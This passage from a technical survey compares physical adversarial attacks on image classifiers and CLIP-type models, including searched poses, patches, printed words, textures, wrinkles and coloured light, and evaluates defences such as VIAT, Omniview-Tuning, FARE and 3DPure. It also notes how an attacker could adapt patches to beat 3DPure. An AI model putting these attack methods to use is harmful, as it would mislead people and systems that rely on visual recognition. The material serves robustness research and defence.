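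*Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) found that a patch is more successful across a range of rotations and distances when it is optimised over more of that range. Lee and colleagues gave their patch this advantage by optimising it over the same kinds of view as the bottle. But the two did not have equal visible areas, since a bottle shows more of its surface from the side than a thin block does. A larger patch might match the bottle at moderate angles, though even a large one is almost invisible edge-on.

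Close and distant views also conflicted, because a distant camera captures only the coarse parts of a pattern. The average targeted success rate was 80.4% when the program optimised for distant views first and close ones later, 73.7% when it sampled all distances throughout, and 67.0% when it started with close views.

The texture also worked on a real robot. In 30 trials for each combination of object and setting, printed cubes and cylinders attracted the robot 50 to 73% of the time, compared with 72 to 76% in simulation. These trials did not include a flat patch. Judging by *Tex3D*, an unusual surface alone is unlikely to have such a strong effect. On one of its sets of object-handling tasks, random noise on an object raised a robot's failure rate from 11.8% to 18.8%, while an optimised texture raised it to 81.1%.

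These percentages don't apply to CLIP, because the robot's policy outputs movements rather than choosing among labels. But the geometry is the same for any camera, so a patch on an object should also lose much of its effect on a zero-shot classifier when viewed at a steep angle.

### The attacks side by side

The table lists the strongest result against a zero-shot classifier for each kind of change. Unless otherwise noted, the percentages are accuracies before and after the change.

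| Change | What the attacker controls | Knowledge needed | Range of views | Visibility | Strongest zero-shot result | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pose | Nothing | None | Any | Odd position, nothing added | Ibrahim and colleagues: 31.9% to 15.9% | Only everyday views in videos |
| Searched pose | Rotation, position, size in the picture | Model's scores, or a surrogate | A small region around one pose | Odd position, nothing added | AdvDreamer: 98.0% to 18.0%, generated pictures | Yes, 12 objects: 100% to 51.3% |
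| Patch | A small area | Model's scores, or a surrogate | Best when facing the camera, weak beyond 60° | Easy to see, but can pass for a logo | Zhang and colleagues: 91.4% targeted success | Only on conventional classifiers |
| Printed words | A note or label | A guess at the candidate labels | Wherever the words are legible | Easy to read, but looks harmless | SCAM: 99.1% to 26.6%, typed digitally | Yes, handwritten: 99.1% to 40.1% |
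| Whole-surface texture | All colours on the object | Gradients of the model or a surrogate | All sides, with some weak views | Usually a bold pattern | Zeybey and colleagues: 91.2% to 35.4%, new views of a scene built from altered photographs | Only on conventional classifiers |
| Wrinkles | Shape and shading of ripples | Model's scores | The one photograph | Noticeable | Hu and colleagues: 97% to 43% | No |
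| Light | A coloured triangle | Model's scores | One camera position | Visible only while switched on | Zhao and colleagues: 93% to 11% | Yes, a few filmed objects |

The numbers in the sixth column shouldn't be used to rank the attacks, because the models started from different accuracies. Random rotation lowered accuracy by 16 points and a coloured triangle lowered it by 82, but the model tested with rotation was right only 31.9% of the time to begin with. Rotation removed half of the correct answers, and the triangle removed 88%. Even those shares are hard to compare, because the rotated objects were renders from 54 classes and the triangle appeared on photographs chosen from 30 categories.

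The tests also differ in their candidate labels, with only two in SCAM and 80 in the light test. With 80 labels, the model would have many more alternatives to the written word, which might not be on the list.

The patch figure is a targeted success rate, which sets an upper limit on accuracy. If 91.4% of the pictures received the attacker's chosen wrong label, the model classified at most 8.6% correctly. But an accuracy of 11% under coloured light doesn't show how often an attacker could have obtained one particular label. In some tests, Hu and colleagues measure the share of pictures whose label changed. This would count a change from a wrong label to the right one as a success, although that makes little difference when the model starts at 97% accuracy.

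The attacks also differed in how many designs they could try. The search for light patterns could try more than twice as many per photograph as the search for logos, and almost 30 times as many as the search for wrinkles. The pose, patch, wrinkle and light attacks each fitted their change to a single picture. A texture for a whole object is harder to design because it must work from many sides, but the figure in its row doesn't come from one fixed texture.

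Comparisons within a single study are safer, such as AdvDreamer's comparison of random and searched poses or SCAM's comparison of handwritten and typed words. Comparing the wrinkle and light attacks is almost as safe, because they share the same models, starting accuracies and a similar set of photographs, but their searches differ in length.

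## Which object categories fail most often

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between objects, which matter when an attacker can choose the object. In AdvDreamer's filmed test, OpenCLIP's 51.3% accuracy could mean that it recognised each of the 12 objects in about half the frames, or that it always recognised six and never the others.

Most of the attack studies report overall results rather than results by category. The studies of AdvDreamer (Ruan and colleagues), coloured light (Zhao and colleagues) and TT3D (Huang and colleagues) each used 30 categories, but their main results are averages over all of them. The ImageNet-V accuracies given earlier also combine all classes. No attack on pose and texture together has turned up, so there is no category ranking for combined attacks. Alcorn and colleagues give the most detailed results for poses, and Zeybey and colleagues for altered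 surfaces.

### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues rendered each of their 30 objects in three million random poses, a million at each of three light levels. Inception-v3 recognised them this often:

| Accuracy | Objects |
|---|---|
| Over 20% | Umbrella 49.9%, street sign 26.3%, motor scooter 20.5% |
| 10–20% | Cell phone 15.0%, traffic light 15.0%, bald eagle 13.3% |
| 5–10% | German shepherd 9.6%, backpack 8.6%, tiger cat 7.4%, park bench 5.7%, forklift 5.2% |
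| 2–5% | Garbage truck 4.9%, fire engine 4.3%, ambulance 3.6%, school bus 3.5%, jeans 2.7%, cab 2.6%, sports car 2.5%, golf cart 2.1%, recreational vehicle 2.1% |
| 1–2% | Parking meter 1.3%, trailer truck 1.3% |
| Under 1% | Police van 0.95%, tow truck 0.87%, pickup 0.86%, minibus 0.83%, minivan 0.66%, beach wagon 0.60%, moving van 0.45%, jeep 0.29% |

Vehicles failed most often, with a median accuracy of 2.1%, compared with 9.6% for the other 11 objects. All eight objects below 1% are vehicles. Vehicles tend to fail in the same poses. When Alcorn and colleagues varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles and kept the other pose values fixed, 83% of the poses made Inception-v3 misclassify all 15, so an attacker who finds a bad pose for one vehicle could probably use it on another.

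The order of the objects is similar for YOLOv3 and Inception-v3. Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on 13 of them, in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. The rank correlation between the two models' accuracies is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It rises to about 0.8 without the jeans, which YOLOv3 only had to label "person". But both models were tested on the same 3D umbrella and 3D school bus, so their agreement is weak evidence about other umbrellas and buses. Both are also older models with fixed label lists, and the order could be different for a current zero-shot model.

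### Eight objects with altered surfaces

The table shows CLIP's results on renders of eight scenes, one per object class, that Zeybey and colleagues reconstructed. The confidence column is the average probability CLIP gave the correct label in the unaltered scene. All figures except those in the fourth column come from the held-out cameras.

| Object | Confidence, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered, reconstruction cameras | Accuracy, altered, held-back cameras | Right label in top five, altered |
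|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 98% | 100% | 9% | 83% | 100% |
| Couch | 84% | 100% | 80% | 83% | 100% |
| Cake | 78% | 100% | 11% | 33% | 83% |
| Apple | 75% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Hair dryer | 74% | 83% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| Suitcase | 67% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Mouse | 63% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Motorcycle | 49% | 67% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The attack was less effective on the couch because it altered only one of the two in the scene. That explanation does not apply to the hydrant, which CLIP misclassified in every altered photograph but recognised in five of the six held-out views.

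CLIP's starting confidence may explain this. Apart from the motorcycle, the objects CLIP recognised most confidently before the attack were also those it recognised most often from the held-back cameras afterwards. From the reconstruction cameras, CLIP gave correct answers only for the three objects with the highest starting confidence. Reconstruction blurs some of the adversarial noise, and an object with high starting confidence may need to regain less of its original appearance to be recognised again.

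This pattern comes from eight objects, one of which was only partly attacked, and the percentages are based on very few pictures. Judging by the reported fractions, the motorcycle had only three held-out views, so its 33% means one correct answer.

### Thin and flat objects

Flat objects might be expected to fail more often because they have edge-on views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found two accidental views among the 72 views of one painting and none for the side table mentioned earlier. A high-backed cushion also had an unstable view, but it was unfamiliar rather than accidental.

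Edge-on views are too rare to lower average accuracy much. Like a patch, a flat sheet turned by an angle $\varphi$ shows a share $|\cos\varphi|$ of its area. If its orientation is completely random, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so

$$\Pr\big(|\cos\varphi|<c\big)=c$$

A flat sheet shows less than a tenth of its area in only a tenth of orientations, so failing in all of them would lower a model's average accuracy by at most 10 points. In Alcorn and colleagues' test, the street sign and the cell phone, both flat, had the second and fourth highest accuracies of the 30 objects.

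However, an attacker needs only one bad view, so flatness matters much more for worst-case accuracy than for average accuracy, and the two measures can rank the same objects differently. Thick objects can have accidental views too. The dresser that LLaVA-1.5 described as a book is a deep box, but it looks like a flat rectangle when the camera points squarely at one side.

An object that models classify well on average can still have views that they get wrong. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a real umbrella, street sign, cell phone and pair of jeans, and found strange angles at which Inception-v3 misclassified each of them, including the umbrella, which had been the easiest object in the simulation.

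### Rare views and similar labels

Models may also fail on some views because those views are rare in the training data. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified and searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training pictures of the same class for the five closest matches. They found no picture in a similar pose for objects including a cell phone, a school bus and a garbage truck.

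This supports the idea that the poses were rare in training, but it doesn't explain why accuracy is higher for some objects than others. Accuracy for the cell phone was four times that for the school bus, although the search found no match for either. The search compared pictures by their vectors in AlexNet. If AlexNet gives two upside-down buses very different vectors, the search could miss a match that a person would notice. A proper test would count how often each category appears at each angle in the training data and compare the counts with accuracy.

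The effect of a rare view also depends on the other candidate labels. Michalkiewicz and colleagues think the mattress was mistaken for a laptop because training data contains many more laptops than mattresses that look like this. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trains on 1,000 pictures of mattresses, including ten that show only a thin slab, and 5,000 pictures of laptops, including 500 that show a similar shape. If the model has learned these frequencies, it will favour "laptop" by 50 to 1 for such a shape. If "laptop" isn't among the candidates, the mattress may still get the right label.

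Mix-ups between similar vehicles are unlikely to be the main reason vehicles did so badly. Inception-v3 has separate labels for jeeps, minivans, pickups and beach wagons, so calling a jeep a pickup counts as an error. But YOLOv3, which has only a few broad vehicle labels such as "car", "truck" and "bus", also did badly. It correctly labelled 17.2% of poses for the beach wagon, 4.1% for the police van, 1.9% for the trailer truck, 1.1% for the moving van and 0.3% for the school bus, compared with 67.2% for the umbrella. The comparison with Inception-v3 is imperfect, because these poses had already fooled that model and because a detector can also fail by not finding the object.

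In a zero-shot test, one extra name on the list can change which category looks vulnerable. In this invented example, a mug and a lamp lose the same amount of similarity when someone turns them:

| Picture | Right label | Best wrong label | Best wrong label after adding "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, upright | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Mug, turned | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Lamp, upright | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
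| Lamp, turned | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The model classifies all four pictures correctly with the original list, but it gets the turned mug wrong when the list includes "cup". Mugs appear more sensitive to rotation than lamps.

Top-five accuracy helps distinguish a narrow miss from a complete failure. In Zeybey and colleagues' held-back views, CLIP ranked the right label for the apple first only a third of the time, but always placed it in the top five. It placed the right label for the mouse in the top five in only 40% of the views, so the attack had pushed that label much further down.

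### Distinctive surfaces

Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random-pose test with five balls. Inception-v3 misclassified three soccer balls in 4%, 4% and 5% of poses, but a volleyball in 47% and a ping-pong ball in 48%. Shape alone can't explain this gap, because a ball has the same outline from every side. Many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

One likely reason Inception-v3 recognized soccer balls more often than ping-pong balls is that a soccer ball's black-and-white pattern is visible from every side, while a ping-pong ball has hardly any pattern. Alcorn and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that ImageNet's pictures of soccer balls may be more varied. If the soccer balls appeared about as large in the pictures as the other objects, the results also show that Inception-v3 can recognize an object despite random rotation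 and distance.

The vehicles only partly fit this explanation. The school bus, ambulance and fire engine, which usually have distinctive colours or markings, scored between 3.5% and 4.3%, while the jeep, minivan and pickup all scored below 1%. But the police van scored only 0.95%, even though it usually has distinctive markings too.

A distinctive surface could make an object easier to recognise under a pose attack but harder to recognise under a texture attack. If a model recognises a soccer ball mainly by its black and white patches, it should still recognise the ball when it rolls, but paint should easily disguise it. The category that best resists a pose attack might then be among the worst under a texture attack. Testing this would require running both attacks on the same objects with the same model and labels.

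### How far to trust a ranking

Small samples can produce a convincing ranking by chance. If a model recognises a share $a$ of $n$ independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With ten pictures and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is 31 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Two such categories would have to differ by about 44 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 96 pictures per category.

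With only ten photographs in each of 30 categories, as in the lighting study, at least one category is likely to look exceptionally weak by chance. Even if the true accuracy were 50% in every category, there would be an 81% chance that at least one scored 20% or lower. Readers of a ranking would then look for a reason why that category came last.

More views of the same object don't solve the problem, because a model that fails on one view of a stool is more likely to fail on the next. If a category has $n$ pictures, with $m$ of each object, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same object, the pictures are worth only about

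$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. ImageNet-V+ has about 1,000 pictures per class, roughly 100 of each of ten objects. If $\rho$ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, those 1,000 pictures would be worth about 20, and the margin would be 22 points instead of 3.

With one object, adding views cannot raise the effective number of pictures above $1/\rho$, which is two in this example. Alcorn and colleagues' three million poses measure accuracy for their umbrella to within a tenth of a point, but they provide only about as much evidence about umbrellas in general as two pictures would. Accuracy for a single object also depends on the set-up. For the median object, it differed by 2.3 points between the best and worst light levels, so two objects only a point or two apart might rank in the opposite order at a different light level.

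The ranking also depends on whether a study measures the loss in percentage points or as a share of the correct answers CLIP gave before the attack. In images from the held-back cameras, Zeybey and colleagues' attack lowered CLIP's accuracy on the apple from 100% to 33% and on the hair dryer from 83% to 17%. Both drops are about 67 points, but CLIP lost four fifths of its correct answers on the hair dryer and two thirds on the apple, so the hair dryer looks more vulnerable only when the loss is measured as a share. CLIP lost all its correct answers on both the suitcase and the mouse, but the suitcase looks more vulnerable in percentage points. Its accuracy fell by 100 points and the mouse's by 80, because CLIP had misclassified one view of the mouse even before the attack.

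### Patterns across studies

In several pose studies, models mislabel objects because of their outline. Examples include the mattress, the dresser and Ollikka and colleagues' stretcher. Alcorn and colleagues also report that Inception-v3 labelled a real photograph of a street sign "spatula", and a render in the same pose got the same label. The researchers picked most of these examples because they are striking, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

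Coloured light seems to cause different errors. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, OpenCLIP labelled a banana "bicycle" and MetaCLIP labelled a bed "kite", although neither pair looks alike. A heat map suggests that OpenCLIP's attention had moved from the banana to the wheel of a cart in the photograph. If so, the error depended on what else was in the picture, and a category could look vulnerable because people tend to photograph it in cluttered scenes.

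The computer mouse is one of the few objects that did badly under two kinds of attack. CLIP failed on every held-out view of a mouse with an altered surface, and in Zhao and colleagues' filmed tests, a question-answering assistant mistook a mouse for a remote control under coloured light. But the first result covers five views of a single mouse and the second is a selected example, so they don't establish that mice are unusually vulnerable.

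Results differ greatly between objects under both random poses and altered surfaces, but no ranking of categories has been confirmed across studies. The poor results for vehicles and the good results for soccer balls come from Alcorn and colleagues, and the link between results and starting confidence comes from eight scenes tested by Zeybey and colleagues.

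## Defences and what they protect against

A defence can change how a model is trained, clean up a picture before the model classifies it, or gather more pictures of the same object. Researchers have tried each of these against unusual viewpoints, patches or textures, but much of the work on defending CLIP deals only with pixel-bounded attacks. A reported gain applies to the attacks tested, and is more convincing if the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

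### Training on the worst viewpoints

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model while it is still learning and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. The paper that introduced GMVFool applies this idea to viewpoints and calls the method VIAT, for viewpoint-invariant adversarial training. Ruan and colleagues look for model weights $W$ that solve

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{p(v_i)}\Big\{\mathbb E_{v_i\sim p}\big[\mathcal L(f_W(R(v_i)),y_i)\big]+\lambda\,H(p(v_i))\Big\}$$

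The inner maximization is GMVFool's search, which learns a spread-out distribution of viewpoints where the classifier does badly for each object $i$. The outer minimization adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce its errors on views drawn from those distributions.

At GMVFool's three minutes per object, a full search over 1,000 objects takes 50 GPU hours, so repeating it in each of 60 training rounds would take 3,000. VIAT therefore runs a long search only once for each object. In later rounds, it updates only a random selection of objects from each class, with ten search steps each. For half of each object's training, it uses bad viewpoints found for another object in the same class. This works because viewpoints that are bad for one sofa tend to be bad for others, and sharing them keeps the model from adapting to a few narrow distributions. Omniview-Tuning, a later paper by some of the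 same researchers, reports that VIAT takes around 400 GPU hours for a ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects.

Those objects come from IM3D, the collection of synthetic objects behind ImageNet-V+. VIAT trains on 90% of them and keeps the rest for testing. The table compares it with simply adding rendered views to the training pictures:

| Training pictures | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
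|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus usual views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus adversarial views (VIAT) | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Random views alone account for about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of ViT-B/16's. The search adds 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs.

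VIAT's gains are much smaller on real objects in views that were not chosen to fool the model. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CO3D from 64.7% to 66.0%, and on videos of chairs from 38.8% to 39.8%. These sets contain fewer extreme views, so VIAT had less to correct, but the results also show that a large gain on renders is a poor predictor of the gain in everyday use.

On ImageNet-V+, VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11.8% to 75.5%. That figure is less reliable than the ones in the table because the model had trained on about 900 of the 1,000 IM3D objects shown in ImageNet-V+. All of these models are conventional classifiers with fixed labels, and Ruan and colleagues did not apply VIAT to CLIP.

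### What the viewpoint certificate guarantees

To get a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good a search is, Ruan and colleagues developed ViewRS. It adds random noise to a starting viewpoint, renders the object from each of the resulting viewpoints, and returns the label that wins on average. If the winning label has an average probability of at least $p_A$, it stays the winner for every starting viewpoint within a distance

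$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With their $\sigma$ of 0.1 and a $p_A$ of 90%, the radius is $0.1\times1.28=0.128$.

A radius of 0.1 allows the camera to move up to 18 degrees around the object, and up to 3 and 7 degrees in the other two angles. It can't reach these maximums at the same time, because the radius limits the combined change in all six viewpoint values. If the change is shared equally among them, the camera can circle the object by only about 7 degrees.

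VIAT raised the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 result is close to the highest radius possible in this test. Ruan and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy viewpoints per object and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, so even a classifier that labelled every viewpoint correctly would have received a radius of only about 0.25.

The guarantee also covers only the averaged classifier, not the original one, and applies only to NeRF renders around one ordinary starting view. Even a radius of 0.201 allows only 36 degrees around the object, while GMVFool can search the full circle. Using the averaged classifier on a new object requires a 3D reconstruction of it, which a system that receives a single photograph doesn't have.

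### How Omniview-Tuning works

Omniview-Tuning is a method for CLIP-type models that takes less compute. It needs pictures of each object from many viewpoints, with captions, so Ruan and colleagues assembled MVCap, a collection of 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects. Roughly half are renders of 24,495 3D models, each seen from 100 random positions above the ground, and the rest are video frames of real objects.

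The captions came from InstructBLIP, an image-captioning model. It had the same weakness the project was meant to fix, describing one couch as a bed from some angles. Ruan and colleagues solved this by including the object's category in each prompt.

For each object, the method computes a central vector from the vectors of its views. A view counts for more if it is close to its five nearest neighbours, so unusual views have little influence on the centre. The method then selects the views farthest from the centre and pulls them towards it. The loss for one object is

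$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ITC}}+\lambda\sum_{j\in O}\max\big(d(z_j,z_C)+m,\ 0\big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{ITC}}$ is the usual loss for matching pictures to captions, $O$ is the set of farthest views, $d(z_j,z_C)$ is the cosine distance between view $j$ and the centre, and $m$ is a margin. Ruan and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and use the five farthest views for $O$.

Suppose a stool has only six views, and the method pulls in the farthest two. Four views from the side are 0.04 apart from each other, 0.16 from a view from high up, and 0.30 from a view straight down. The last two are 0.10 apart. Each view's weight is proportional to one divided by its summed distance to the other five:

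| View | Summed distance to the others | Weight | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four side views | 0.58 | 19.1% | 0.025 |
| From high up | 0.74 | 15.0% | 0.086 |
| Straight down | 1.30 | 8.5% | 0.205 |

With a margin of zero, the stool adds $0.086+0.205=0.291$ to the caption loss. Training reduces this by moving the two views from above towards the centre, without directly moving the side views. Comparing every pair of views instead would take 15 comparisons for this stool and 4,950 for an object with 100 views.

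The margin $m$ has no effect as printed, because a cosine distance is never negative and a positive $m$ only adds a constant. If the program subtracts the margin instead, a value of 0.1 would leave the view from high up alone and pull in only the view from straight above. The paper doesn't give the value of $m$.

Ruan and colleagues freeze CLIP's text encoder and most of its image encoder to preserve the model's existing capabilities, and train two small additions. The first, LoRA, changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, so changing a 768 by 768 matrix requires training about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The second is a module that transforms the image encoder's output vector and contributes 10% of the result. For ViT-B/32, the two additions have 6.6 million trainable parameters, out of 151 million in the whole model.

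One training cycle takes about 12 GPU hours for the smaller encoders and 60 for ViT-L/14. If a cycle is one pass through all the training images, ViT-B/32 needed about three cycles, or 36 GPU hours. That is far less than VIAT's 400, although the two figures may have been measured on different GPUs.

### Gains and losses from Omniview-Tuning

The table shows accuracy before and after tuning. OOD-CV contains photographs of objects in unusual poses, and MIRO contains objects photographed from many sides. ImageNet-R consists of artworks and other renditions.

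| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4% → 61.9% | 65.7% → 72.2% | 77.3% → 79.3% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
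| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |

OpenCLIP improved on all four viewpoint tests, but the smaller encoder lost almost 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, while the larger one lost less. MetaCLIP, the best of these models before tuning, improved on the two ImageNet viewpoint sets and got slightly worse on the other two.

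Ruan and colleagues report that the smaller OpenCLIP lost 2.6 points on average across five tests that use unusual images but not unusual viewpoints. That average includes a gain of 8 points on ImageNet-O, an odd test on which larger versions of CLIP score lower than smaller ones. Without ImageNet-O, the average loss is about 5 points.

Their other experiments suggest that most of the gain comes from teaching the encoder that different views show the same object. When they tuned OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 on the same pictures with only the caption loss, its average on the viewpoint tests rose by 2.6 points. Adding the extra module brought the gain to 4.1 points, and pulling the representations of different views together brought it to 8.9. Focusing on the farthest views added little. ViT-B/32 averaged 52.6% with those views and 51.5% with randomly chosen ones.

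None of these tests includes a new search for viewpoints that fool the tuned model, so the gain on ImageNet-V+ shows only that the model better resists attacks transferred from other models.

### Shared objects and shared classes

MVCap also includes IM3D, so the tuning data covers the same objects as ImageNet-V+, and Ruan and colleagues don't describe holding any of them out. The images differ, since MVCap has random views and ImageNet-V+ has adversarial ones, but Omniview-Tuning may have trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to different views of the objects it was later tested on.

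The gains are larger where the test objects overlap with the training objects. The smaller OpenCLIP gained 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+ but an average of 5.3 on the other three viewpoint tests. For ViT-L/14, the gains were 16.6 and 6.4 points. The tests also differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement, so overlap may not explain the whole gap. For new objects, 5 or 6 points is a more cautious estimate of the gain than 22.

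Whether the tuned model is still a zero-shot classifier is also debatable. Users can still give it new class names without retraining it, but the tuning data includes ImageNet's training photographs, and both ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ use ImageNet classes. Those tests therefore measure accuracy on classes the model was tuned on, which isn't zero-shot classification in the sense used here. CIFAR-100 is a better test of whether the model still handles labels outside its tuning data, and the smaller OpenCLIP did much worse on it after tuning. A fairer experiment would leave a set of classes and all their objects out of the tuning data, then search for viewpoints that make the model misclassify those objects.

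### Training CLIP against pixel changes

Two other methods, TeCoA and FARE, fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs with small adversarial changes to their pixels. TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, uses the photographs' labels. For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, it minimises

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_y(z)$$

so the encoder learns to keep the right label even for the worst altered picture $z$ within the pixel limit $\varepsilon$. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this considers only ImageNet's class names and can distort how CLIP handles others. Their own method, FARE, ignores labels and minimises

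$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the encoder before fine-tuning. The vector of an altered picture thus has to stay near the original encoder's vector for the unaltered one. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that two nearby image vectors must also have similar cosine similarities with any text. If the distance between them is 1% of their length, no similarity can differ by more than 0.02, so a label that led by more than 0.04 still wins. This holds for any list of class names, which makes FARE better suited to zero-shot use.

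The table shows results for ViT-L/14, with both methods trained at a limit of 4/255. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet:

| Encoder | ImageNet | Other datasets | Attacked within 2/255 | Attacked within 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

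Schlarmann and colleagues computed these attacks with full access to the attacked model, including the fine-tuned encoders, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the model secret. Fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. But both methods reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from the other datasets, TeCoA by 19 points and FARE by 12.

There is no strong reason to expect either method to help with pose. When a stool turns and its dark leg uncovers part of a white wall, many pixels change by more than 100 brightness steps, whereas this training changes each pixel by at most four. The encoder is not trained on changes like that, and by learning to ignore faint patterns it may lose details that help identify an object from an unusual side.

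The Omniview-Tuning paper provides some evidence. Ruan and colleagues put four versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder into LLaVA-13B, which then described pictures. A description counted as correct if it named the object's category:

| Image encoder | Ordinary photographs (OOD-CV) | Ordinary renders (IM3D) | Adversarial views (ImageNet-V+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 45.4% | 48.7% | 21.2% |
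| TeCoA | 42.4% | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| FARE | 43.9% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Omniview-Tuning | 45.7% | 50.4% | 26.4% |

TeCoA and FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP on adversarial views, but they also did worse on ordinary renders of the same objects. Part of their low score must therefore come from the renders themselves or from the variety of ordinary views. TeCoA and FARE were about a third as accurate on adversarial views as on ordinary renders, while ordinary CLIP was 44% as accurate and the tuned encoder 52%.

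The results on photographs are clearer evidence that pose itself is a problem for TeCoA. It scored 3 points below ordinary CLIP on the ordinary OOD-CV photographs, but 11 points below it on those with unusual poses (37.4% against 48.6%). Omniview-Tuning scored 48.2% on the unusual poses, so it didn't help there either. Its advantage in this experiment was limited to synthetic objects, and it had probably seen most or all of them during tuning.

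### Rebuilding the object before classifying it

A defence can also leave CLIP unchanged and alter the picture before classification. 3DPure, a 2025 method, removes the background, uses TripoSR to build a 3D model of the object from a single photograph, and renders a new picture for CLIP. In *Allegory of the Cave*, Päivänsalo, Chang and colleagues expect this to remove patterns that don't belong to a plausible 3D object.

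They tested it on about 1,000 pictures per dataset with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. The patches were 64 pixels square, or 8% of the picture. Each pair of figures shows CLIP's accuracy alone and with 3DPure:

| Pictures and labels | No attack | Patch on the object | Patch anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D | 80.6% / 62.9% | 8.4% / 43.9% | 1.3% / 18.7% |
| Caltech101 | 90.3% / 75.7% | 8.9% / 60.4% | 2.0% / 25.6% |
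| Birds, 200 species | 64.2% / 41.0% | 3.3% / 18.3% | 0.3% / 6.7% |
| Birds, six broad labels | 100% / 99.5% | 5.9% / 97.0% | 0.5% / 97.1% |

3DPure undid much of the damage from patches on the object, but it also lowered scores on unattacked pictures by 15 to 23 points, except in the easiest test. The last two rows use the same photographs of birds. The defence looks almost perfect with six broad labels such as "bird" and "car", but it restores the correct label for few pictures when the labels are 200 species. Reconstruction evidently keeps the general form of a bird but loses the details that separate one species from another.

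Päivänsalo and colleagues treat a patch on the object as the worst case, because the program that separates the object from its background should delete a patch in the background. Their results contradict this, as patches that could go anywhere did more damage in three of the four rows. An unrestricted attack can put the patch in a more effective position, and a large patch may also disrupt the separation program.

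The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. Päivänsalo and colleagues computed the patches against CLIP alone. One of their pixel attacks used random shifts and distortions of the picture, which make an attack more robust, but it didn't account for TripoSR either. An attacker who knew about 3DPure could submit candidate patches to the whole system and keep those that still work after reconstruction.

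3DPure is also unlikely to stop the other physical attacks. An accurate reconstruction of a stool should reproduce any texture that covers it. A stool on its side stays that way, because the renderer uses the original viewpoint. Choosing another viewpoint might make it appear upright, but the program would have to determine which way is up, and TripoSR would have to fill in the surfaces that the camera didn't see. When Päivänsalo and colleagues rotated the camera around reconstructed birds, CLIP was generally most accurate from the original side.

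### A camera that moves

A robot can look at a suspicious object from another side. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system called REIN-EAD to do this. After each picture, one part of the system combines the new view with what it has already seen and updates its prediction, and another part chooses the next camera movement. During training, the system receives a reward

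$$r_t=\mathcal L_{t-1}-\gamma\,\mathcal L_t$$

where $\mathcal L_t$ is the prediction loss after step $t$ and $\gamma$ controls how much later rewards count. If a new view lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the reward is about 1.5. A view that leaves the loss at 2.0 earns only 0.1.

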